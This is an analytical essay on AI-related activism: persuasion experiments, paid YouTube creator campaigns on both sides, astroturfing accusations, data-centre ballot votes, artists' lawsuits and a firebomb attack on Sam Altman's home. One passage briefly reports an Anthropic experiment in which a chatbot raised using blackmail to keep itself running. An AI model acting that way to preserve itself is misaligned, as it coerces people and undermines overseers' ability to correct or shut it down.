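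The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and there was no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The survey suggests that an hour of argument can persuade people when a single sentence can't, but only if they are willing to listen for that long. The survey had no question about whether they planned to do anything afterwards.

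The tone of a warning may affect fear and support for regulation differently. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a post by Johanna on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on a study of 1,200 Americans ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A fearful tone raised people's perception of the risk most, but a more hopeful appeal produced more support for regulating AI. This fits Kim Witte's account of fear appeals, in which people face a danger only if they think something can be done about it.

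A single survey of this kind is a weak basis for a campaign. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts tested how Americans responded to written arguments for AI risk. The first results were so confusing that it ran four versions of the survey.

### Changed minds and real signatures

These results would be more useful to organisers if messages that changed opinions also produced action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether they do, with a total of 14,779 British adults. The experiments measured opinions and real petition signatures in the same people. An AI model did the persuading, but most of the causes were unrelated to AI, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. One petition opposed facial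 recognition, and none was about AI risk in general.

Participants first said how much they supported a petition and the organisation behind it. Most then had a conversation with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations typically lasted about seven minutes. Afterwards, participants could go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they finished every step.

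The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also included a duller task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. People who had talked about the petition made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the child poverty petition. As with the tree-planting task in the climate experiment, persuading people to make an effort seems to have been much harder than persuading them to do something easy.

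The second experiment compared eight strategies for persuading people. One supplied facts about the issue, one tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and another helped people plan when, where and how they would act. A combined version let the chatbot use any of the strategies. The table shows the increase in signing for the four strategies whose figures appear in the paper's main text.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
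|---|---|
| All techniques combined | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Asking for gradually firmer commitments | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Facts improved opinions more than any other strategy but increased signatures the least. The strategies people said they had learned most from also changed opinions the most, but signatures did not follow this pattern. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that reading a definition of AI as a way of detecting patterns in large amounts of data improved participants' understanding of it. But people who understand a problem better may still not know what to do about it.

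Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation across strategies between how much a conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the first experiment had just 15 combinations of model and conversation and the second had eight strategies. With eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any pattern harder to see. Because the analysis compares strategies rather than individuals, it also can't rule out that a person's opinions affect whether they sign.

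In a further analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signatures increased mainly among people who had. This helps to explain the mismatch. A fact-filled message may move a sceptic from opposition to indifference, which is a large change of opinion but does not produce a signature. A supporter's opinion has little room to improve, but the supporter may sign if given only a form and a reason to fill it in that day.

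This matters for AI because so many people already agree with the milder demands. Since 86 per cent of Americans favour independent safety standards even if they slow development, a campaign for such standards may gain more by giving supporters something to do than by persuading the remaining 14 per cent. A campaign for an international pause has more people to persuade and may need to start with facts. The rankings from Seismic and Social Change Lab don't show which message would get the most signatures from people who already agree.

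Hackenburg and colleagues' appeal to empathy and moral outrage raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 percentage points, about as much as most of the alternatives. The largest difference between single techniques, the one between planning and facts, was about 50 signatures for every 1,000 people. Getting people to engage at all probably matters more than the choice of technique. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, and few people scrolling through videos would give a petition that long.

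### The missing test of jokes and blame

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hackenburg and colleagues compared ridicule or memes with plain warnings, and Social Change Lab ranked arguments about different harms, not different styles of message. The Seismic test did compare styles as well as themes, but the styles that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss, such as statements of risk, appeals to consensus and storytelling, do not include jokes or blame. This is a large gap in the evidence, since memes and jokes make up so much of what people see about AI. The outrage in the petition experiment also does not closely resemble blame on social media, because it came from a chatbot that described an injustice and then asked for a signature, not from a stranger posting that "tech bros" have ruined everything.

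Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the petition experiment. Each of four groups would read a different post about the same harm, such as a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice. The posts would be a joke about the chatbot, an attack on the company's chief executive, an expression of despair and a plain description. A fifth group would read about something unrelated. The researchers would then invite everyone to sign a real petition on chatbot safety and, a month later, to attend a public meeting about it. If the joke was shared most but its readers were less likely to attend the meeting than people who read the unrelated post, that would be direct evidence of displacement.

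## Campaigns that pay or train online creators

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend several minutes discussing a petition. On YouTube, campaigners first have to get people to watch for that long, and since 2025 groups on both sides of the AI debate have paid or trained creators who know how to hold an audience. View counts roughly show how many people these campaigns reached, but it is much harder to find out what viewers did next.

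### From think tanks to YouTube

Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped place people in AI companies, universities and government, but the public still ranked extinction low among its worries about AI.

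Safety groups turned to creators to reach more people than they could through their own channels. ControlAI is a British non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI that could outdo humans and escape their control). All the videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

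Sponsors don't necessarily win over the creators they pay. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about one of Anthropic's experiments, in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

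Other groups train creators. The Frame fellowship, based in San Francisco, chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first cohort and required them to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Most of them later received funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators.

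In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved to Berkeley for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. They lived rent-free but had to leave if they missed a day's video. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers told fellows they needn't mention AI, partly because they wanted friendly creators they could call on later. The most viewed video was a joke about two best friends. One of the most successful videos about AI, with more than 6 million views, debunked claims about data centres' water use.

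### From watching to writing

ControlAI's website has a tool that lets people email their representatives in as little as 17 seconds. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to contact lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent over 160,000 messages, about five each. The organisation also worked with creators on 14 videos, but its published highlights don't include how many of these people came from the videos. Even if all 30,000 had come from the two large sponsored videos, they would equal less than 1 per cent of the 3.4 million views.

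In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". According to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. ControlAI's collaboration with a bigger channel, Rational Animations, got 1.4 million views but many fewer emails, so its rate was probably below 0.15 per 100 views. The post attributes the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video urging people to write, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link underneath.

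That explanation is plausible, since chatbots that helped people plan how to act also led to more signatures than chatbots that supplied facts. But the two channels have different audiences, and viewers of a small channel may be more devoted. The figure of 2.5 also refers to emails, not people. If Siliconversations' viewers sent about five emails each, as ControlAI's users did overall, about 400 people wrote, or one person for every 200 views.

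Some viewers who write to a lawmaker after watching a creator's video might have written anyway. Neblo (2025) testified to Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that one in seven eligible Americans had contacted their representative in the previous year. Such people probably make up a larger share of the audience for videos about AI policy. If a creator persuades one of them to write about AI instead of housing, the number of people writing to lawmakers doesn't increase.

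### What won over British parliamentarians

By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* presents this support as a sign that online backlash is turning into political pressure.

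ControlAI's staff obtained most of the signatures by contacting parliamentarians, meeting them and asking them to sign. About half of those who did not already support the campaign agreed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters led directly to only about 5 to 10 signatures, or 4 to 8 per cent of the total.

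The timing supports this account. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. Siliconversations released its video on 30 May, and most of the emails came later in the year.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The people who made it acknowledge that their group collaborates with ControlAI, and they recommend funding its briefings. They also counted only direct effects. A member of parliament who received a dozen emails about superintelligence may have been more willing to accept a meeting. If so, the emails helped win a signature that the estimate credits to the briefing.

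Mass letter-writing can work on a larger scale. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a British climate law, and about 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, which became law in 2008. But a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed the campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

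After collecting signatures, ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach.

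By then, lawmakers had other reasons to pay attention. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes their sudden interest that autumn to the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already convinced the American congressman Greg Casar of the danger. Creators may have made constituents more receptive to this news, but nobody has separated the creators' influence from that of the events.

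### Creators who promote AI or oppose rules

The industry's campaigns have more money behind them. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), has raised at least $50 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies and their leading figures before the midterm elections at over $180 million. Most of that money did not go to creators, and the total doesn't measure spending against regulation because it includes money from Anthropic, which funds a rival group that favours stricter rules.

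Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state AI rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google's and Meta's records to show that it found most of them through adverts asking people for their contact details. The group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on these adverts, which had received 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026.

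Each supporter therefore cost about a dollar, and there were 4 or 5 sign-ups for every 100 views. That rate is higher than even Siliconversations', but giving an email address is a smaller commitment than writing to a lawmaker. Some supporters may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One advert read "Congress must act now", while in its template letter the group asked lawmakers to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

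Other campaigns pay influencers directly. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. They took part in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Many of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and only three urged caution about AI. Only one post both disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI.

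The evidence comes from the links in the posts, which sent readers through a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign before opening the article. Many of the final addresses included the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or other action. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also advertised the firm as a way to become "a paid influencer".

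This is good evidence that Urban Legend, which declined to comment, ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence about who paid for them. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, reported no conclusive link to Nvidia, though several campaigns served its interests. The investigation also did not establish how much each influencer earned.

Ridicule may be part of the industry's effort too. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links Leading the Future to accounts that mock its opponents under false identities. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. In October 2025, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the account switched from general jokes to posts about AI. That same day, it began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed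 AI sceptic who had also just started posting about the subject. The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish who ran the accounts.

A larger promised campaign was slow to appear. Innovation Council Action, a group that supports President Trump's AI policies, claimed in March 2026 to have $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending by the group, although the law allowed it to delay reporting some kinds. Model Republic later found connections between the group and some of the Urban Legend campaigns.

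### Accusations of manufactured opinion

Each side accuses the other of astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous movement. The accusation combines the claim that a campaign hides its sponsors with the claim that its supporters don't hold the opinions they express. Most of the available evidence concerns whether campaigns hide their sponsors.

| Campaign | What it pays for | What the public can see |
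|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Creators' projects, with $100,000 a month planned | The institute advertises the funding |
| ControlAI | Sponsored videos | It reports working with creators on 14 videos |
| Irreplaceable | Protest organisers, at $2,000 a week | It advertises the pay but names no donors |
| Build American AI | Adverts and at least one influencer's post | Advertising records, but not a full list of donors |
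| Urban Legend's clients | Clicks and other actions | Most of the posts have no label |

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, blames distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money" largely from effective altruists, whose community tries to do good as efficiently as possible and includes many people worried about AI.

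Donors did spend heavily, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise government policy. Most of the rise in concern that Pew found among Americans aged 30 and over also came before the end of 2023, well before the money reached many video creators. In Free Systems' count of videos from 2026, existential risk accounted for only about 2 per cent of the total reach. Paid videos may have strengthened existing worry but can't have created most of it.

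Andreessen made a similar charge against the July camp, calling AI doomerism a "lifestyle grift" that ran on "unaccountable dark money". His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had just finished an eight-week course for content creators. When asked about manufacturing a movement, one fellow at the camp replied, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." The camp's organisers said they would welcome videos arguing against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one. Nobody had to forbid such videos, because the organisers chose the fellows, who then spent a month living among people worried about AI.

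Irreplaceable is a protest group that recruited students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges. A sceptic in Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* calls it astroturfing. Paying organisers doesn't make a movement fake, since unions do it too, and the students would still have to decide whether to walk out. It is fairer to complain that the group has no list of donors, and that complaint applies equally to Build American AI.

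The investigators have ties of their own. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind Model Republic, is working with a fellow from Frame's second cohort, according to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*. Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, trains and funds journalists who cover AI, and The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses it of "narrative engineering" through its choice of reporters to fund. Readers can check advertising records and link addresses without trusting the people who found them. Claims that a funder influences reporters are harder to check without comparing the stories it paid for with the ones it turned down.

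### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Donors who fund creators need some way to choose among them. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed one with Austin Chen, who runs the funding site Manifund and later co-founded Frame. They multiply the time people spend watching by three quality weights, then divide by the cost:

Score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost in dollars

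Qa is the quality of the audience, where a random person counts as 1 and a more influential person counts as more. Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The benchmark is an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If a donor values two minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles's, that video gets 0.5. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite.

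If a 27-minute film costs $20,000 and gets 507,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it, people watch 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes in total, or about 228 minutes per dollar before weighting. These figures roughly fit *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about superintelligence, although its exact cost is uncertain. If it cost $10,000, the result would double to about 456 minutes per dollar.

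The weights can matter even more. If a donor sets Qa at 4 and the other two weights at 0.5 each, the three multiply to 1 and the score stays at 228. Raising Qa to 12 triples the score to 684. Abramovitch rated Rational Animations' audience at 4 and Miles's at 12, partly because several people credited Miles with influencing their careers. A donor who wants AI to advance faster could make Qm negative and conclude that every extra viewer does harm.

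Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels deliver 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying to promote an existing YouTube video buys about 8 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advert buys about the same, or 24 weighted minutes if its mostly American audience is given a weight of 3. The comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because some of them have much higher audience weights. Advertisers also pay to reach people who didn't choose to watch, whereas many of the channels' viewers may already be interested in AI.

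One video maker also disputed the data, saying that Abramovitch had greatly underestimated the viewing time of his short clips and overstated their cost threefold, and that the correct score was 389 rather than 18. He pointed out that some podcasts had bought views through advertising, and that listeners might finish only 12 per cent of a long episode rather than the assumed 33 per cent. He had an obvious interest in a better score, but errors this large could reverse a ranking. Mox, a San Francisco venue, nevertheless used the measure to raise money for a fellowship for 20 creators, promising donors about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

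### Minutes watched and action taken

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, by the same video maker, raises the more basic objection that minutes watched don't measure action. The Rational Animations collaboration got about 18 times as many views as Siliconversations' video but produced fewer emails. The post also quotes a critic who argues that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that longer works are more likely to move people to act, and that donors are really trying to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to the government. If so, it makes more sense to count those things where possible.

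The post therefore suggests replacing minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view. This would favour videos that ask for something easy and immediate. The post acknowledges that someone who watches an explanation of AI risk at 17 and becomes a safety researcher at 25 would not be counted.

Measuring a campaign such as ControlAI's would require following people through several steps.

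| Step | What to count | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | People rather than views | 1.6 and 1.8 million views for two sponsored videos |
| Writing | People who send a message | From under 0.15 to over 2.5 emails per 100 views |
| Extra writing | People who would not have written otherwise | No estimate |
| Lawmakers' response | Signatures, bills and votes | About 5 to 10 signatures from over 10,000 British emails |
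| Changed rule | New laws or company policies | No example from these campaigns |

The fourth step depends heavily on whom people write to. *Writing Your Representatives* describes two randomised experiments with American state legislators. Three emails were enough to sway the votes of at least a tenth of those contacted in New Hampshire, and 22 calls did the same in Michigan. But a member of Congress typically receives 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. The 2,000 emails from Siliconversations' viewers would come to fewer than four per member if spread evenly across all 535. Creators who want to influence a vote might do better to ask viewers to write to state legislators who are considering a bill.

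ControlAI could fill the gap at the third step by advertising the same video in 100 randomly chosen British constituencies and not in 100 others. It could then compare how many people in each group wrote to their MPs, including through other websites, and how many of those MPs later signed its statement. If more people wrote in the constituencies that got the advertising but no more of their MPs signed, the video would have led people to act without changing what their representatives did.

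## Protests, local opposition and laws

Paid videos have led people to send thousands of emails, but no one has yet shown that the videos changed a rule. By contrast, on one day in November 2026, about 40 American communities voted to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Writers and artists have won contracts and settlements, while protesters who fear AI could cause human extinction have won little so far. These cases show who asked for what, who decided and when, but not what would have happened without the campaigns.

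### Counting the opposition to data centres

Most statistics about the scale of this opposition come from Data Center Watch, part of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

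These totals combine delays with cancellations, so they do not measure the value of projects that residents stopped for good. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) looked at an earlier edition, which counted 142 groups, and noted that permits or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. It also noted that several large projects on the list had met no local opposition, and that their developers had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 could arrive late because of power shortages, permits and opposition together. 10a Labs sells the project-level data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how much of the $130 billion is due to each cause.

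The unpopularity of data centres is clearer from opinion polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 per cent of respondents opposed building one locally, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to data centres rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent by the summer. Differences in the questions may explain why the two pollsters' spring figures differ. The rise is more informative because it comes from one pollster's repeated survey.

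Few opponents of data centres were mainly worried about AI itself. When Gallup asked for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources, especially water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI. Someone who signs a petition against a data centre may therefore have no opinion about AI or its risks.

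### The votes of November 2026

Sources disagree slightly about how many communities voted to restrict data centres on 3 November. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in 10 states, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40 of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) uses a tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 measures were decided in favour of limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects.

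Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the successful measures as bans or halts to all planned facilities, but many were milder. According to National Law Review, the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. This allows a conventional data centre but excludes the enormous campuses that AI companies want. Other measures paused approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) identifies at least six outright bans, and a Kansas measure that prohibits, for ten years, any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. *Make It Make Sense* (Hernández and Cramer, 2026) reported that a citywide ban in Alhambra, California, was passing with nearly 84 per cent of the vote.

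More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones. In a typical initiative, residents draft a rule, collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot and persuade their neighbours to vote for it, so they don't have to win over a reluctant legislature. The opponents did this with little money. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group on the winning side, says that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, although the group has an interest in making the gap look large.

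The influence of data centres on the elections of candidates is harder to measure. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 to 45.1 per cent. But Democrats also won unexpected victories elsewhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, mention national political conditions that strongly disadvantaged Republicans, as well as resentment of the industry. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to show that data centres directly caused candidates' defeats, because voters connected the issue with household bills and taxes. The local measures are better evidence because people were voting on data centres and little else.

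### Why so few videos led to so much action

Energy and data centres accounted for only 6 per cent of the reach of videos resisting AI. This did not hold the campaign back, partly because a local campaign doesn't need a national audience. A video with 2 million views spread evenly across the United States would get only about 60 in a town of 10,000 people. A leaflet or a post on a neighbourhood page can reach more residents, but a count of popular YouTube and TikTok videos would miss both. The small share of video reach therefore doesn't mean that residents talked little about data centres.

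A proposed data centre also has a specific location, and the company usually needs permission to build there. The proposal is often considered at a scheduled hearing, so angry residents can find out when to attend. If the council refuses permission, they know they have won. As with a planned wind farm, residents have a specific grievance and can hope to win.

Concern about utility bills draws people into the dispute over data centres. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time canvassers asked about their problems. A resident who has never used a chatbot can still object to paying for a new power line. Campaigns against data centres can therefore recruit people who disagree about AI, which a campaign against chatbots would struggle to do.

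Existing organisations may matter as much as any of this. Black-led environmental groups in Memphis had long fought pollution before they challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over its facility. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions, residents had previously fought pollution from warehouses and lorries. Campaigners in both cities already had members, meeting places and knowledge of local procedure, all of which people newly worried by a video about superintelligence usually lack.

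The victories have limits as a response to AI risk. A developer can take its proposal to another town, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review suggests that the new limits will make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners will face less competition. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres. That addresses the complaint about bills but does not make the models safer.

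### Artists' campaigns

Artists produce far more of the online anger than opponents of data centres do, but they often have no single organisation to direct it at. In December 2022, illustrators filled the portfolio site ArtStation with copies of an image reading "No to AI generated images". This protest had one clear target, and the site introduced a tag that artists could use to forbid AI training on their work. But ArtStation didn't ban AI images, and the tag could not bind a company that had already copied the pictures from elsewhere. Artists now coordinate takedown requests on TikTok, and a platform can likewise grant each one quickly without changing how anybody trains a model.

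Artists and authors have sued AI companies over the training itself. In January 2023, the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the makers of several image generators, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. Authors who sued Anthropic got a faster result. In 2025 the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The threat of enormous damages for piracy explains the settlement better than online anger does, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but collecting pirated copies was not. The settlement paid authors for past copying but gave them no right to stop AI companies from training on books the companies buy.

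In 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days over several issues, including pay, staffing and AI. Their new contract prevents studios from treating AI output as a writer's work and from requiring writers to use AI. The guild's ability to withhold scripts that the studios needed probably did more to win these terms than online campaigning did. Talk still mattered, since members had to agree on their demands and encourage one another to keep striking. A freelance illustrator with thirty clients has no such contract to renegotiate, and may not know which illustrators her clients would hire if she refused to work.

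British musicians and writers tried to influence a bill after the government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to show the effect they expected the plan to have. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, but the government used its majority in the Commons to remove the requirement, and the bill became law without it in June. But ministers stopped presenting the opt-out as their preferred plan. The campaign had famous supporters, sympathetic newspapers with copyrights of their own and allies in the Lords, so the album alone doesn't explain the change.

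These cases suggest that anger helps artists most when they can withhold something or when a court or platform has to respond to them. They also show how a general complaint about theft splits into separate demands for payment, consent, disclosure and removal, and a company can meet one of these without meeting the others.

### Protests about extinction

In February 2026, about 300 people joined a PauseAI march in London, the group's largest protest so far. Organisers called it a major step forward. Some campaigners have contrasted the turnout with a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to the marchers because marching takes much more time than signing a petition. However, London has about nine million residents, so it has many more potential protesters than a small town.

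Bigger protests may not require much growth. If four students walked out at each of the 100 or more colleges where Irreplaceable planned walkouts, the total would exceed the London turnout. However, people can walk out over jobs or cheating as well as extinction.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives some reasons why marches have stayed small. Researchers and advocates worried about extinction have mostly worked inside companies, governments and think tanks. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Working inside institutions had produced results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. But President Trump later rescinded the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Advocates who rely on a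 few sympathetic officials can lose their gains when those officials leave.

A small protest can also put pressure on a company. In 2025, Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices after a brief PauseAI protest left him frustrated. He argued that campaigners put pressure on a company by coming back every day and "actually being annoying". The hunger strikers drew attention to their cause, but no company had much reason to stop unless its competitors did too, and local officials cannot take up the international treaty that PauseAI wants.

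Campaigners disagree about whether to work with people who oppose AI for other reasons. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, says the two sides can't agree on the facts about some subjects, such as data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that technical experts underestimate the public. She credits the climate movement's success partly to a shared goal, which allowed lawyers, protesters and shareholders to use different tactics. People worried about copyright, jobs, electricity and extinction don't yet have a shared goal.

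Both sides can cite the November votes. A coalition with opponents of data centres would bring in far more people than PauseAI has attracted by itself, but most of those people wanted protection from noise, water shortages and rising bills. If a company solved these problems by building elsewhere and paying for its own power, many of them could reasonably drop their opposition, while those who fear extinction would have gained nothing.

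### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate alight. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes the case against the suspect, a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and threatened the people inside. They say police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

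He also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, to which he pleaded not guilty on 5 May. The charges are unproven. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), his parents and lawyer say he was having a mental health crisis, and the judge agreed to an evaluation. Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reported that gunfire also struck Altman's home days after the fire.

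People began arguing about who was responsible almost immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some of the technology industry's supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of creating a climate of fear. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) made this case more carefully, accepting that questions about AI safety are legitimate but arguing that unstable people may interpret apocalyptic language as a call to arms. Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have contributed, and also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

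Some evidence suggests that the suspect had taken part in online talk about AI risk. The document that prosecutors describe discussed humanity's "impending extinction", and the broadcaster KRDO reports that he had raised the idea of violence against technology executives in an exchange with podcast hosts. His lawyer says that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. None of this establishes what caused the attack. Tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and almost none have attacked anyone, so the belief alone does not explain the attack. It could still influence whom a person in crisis blames, and someone who expects everyone to die may excuse violence more easily than someone who expects higher electricity bills.

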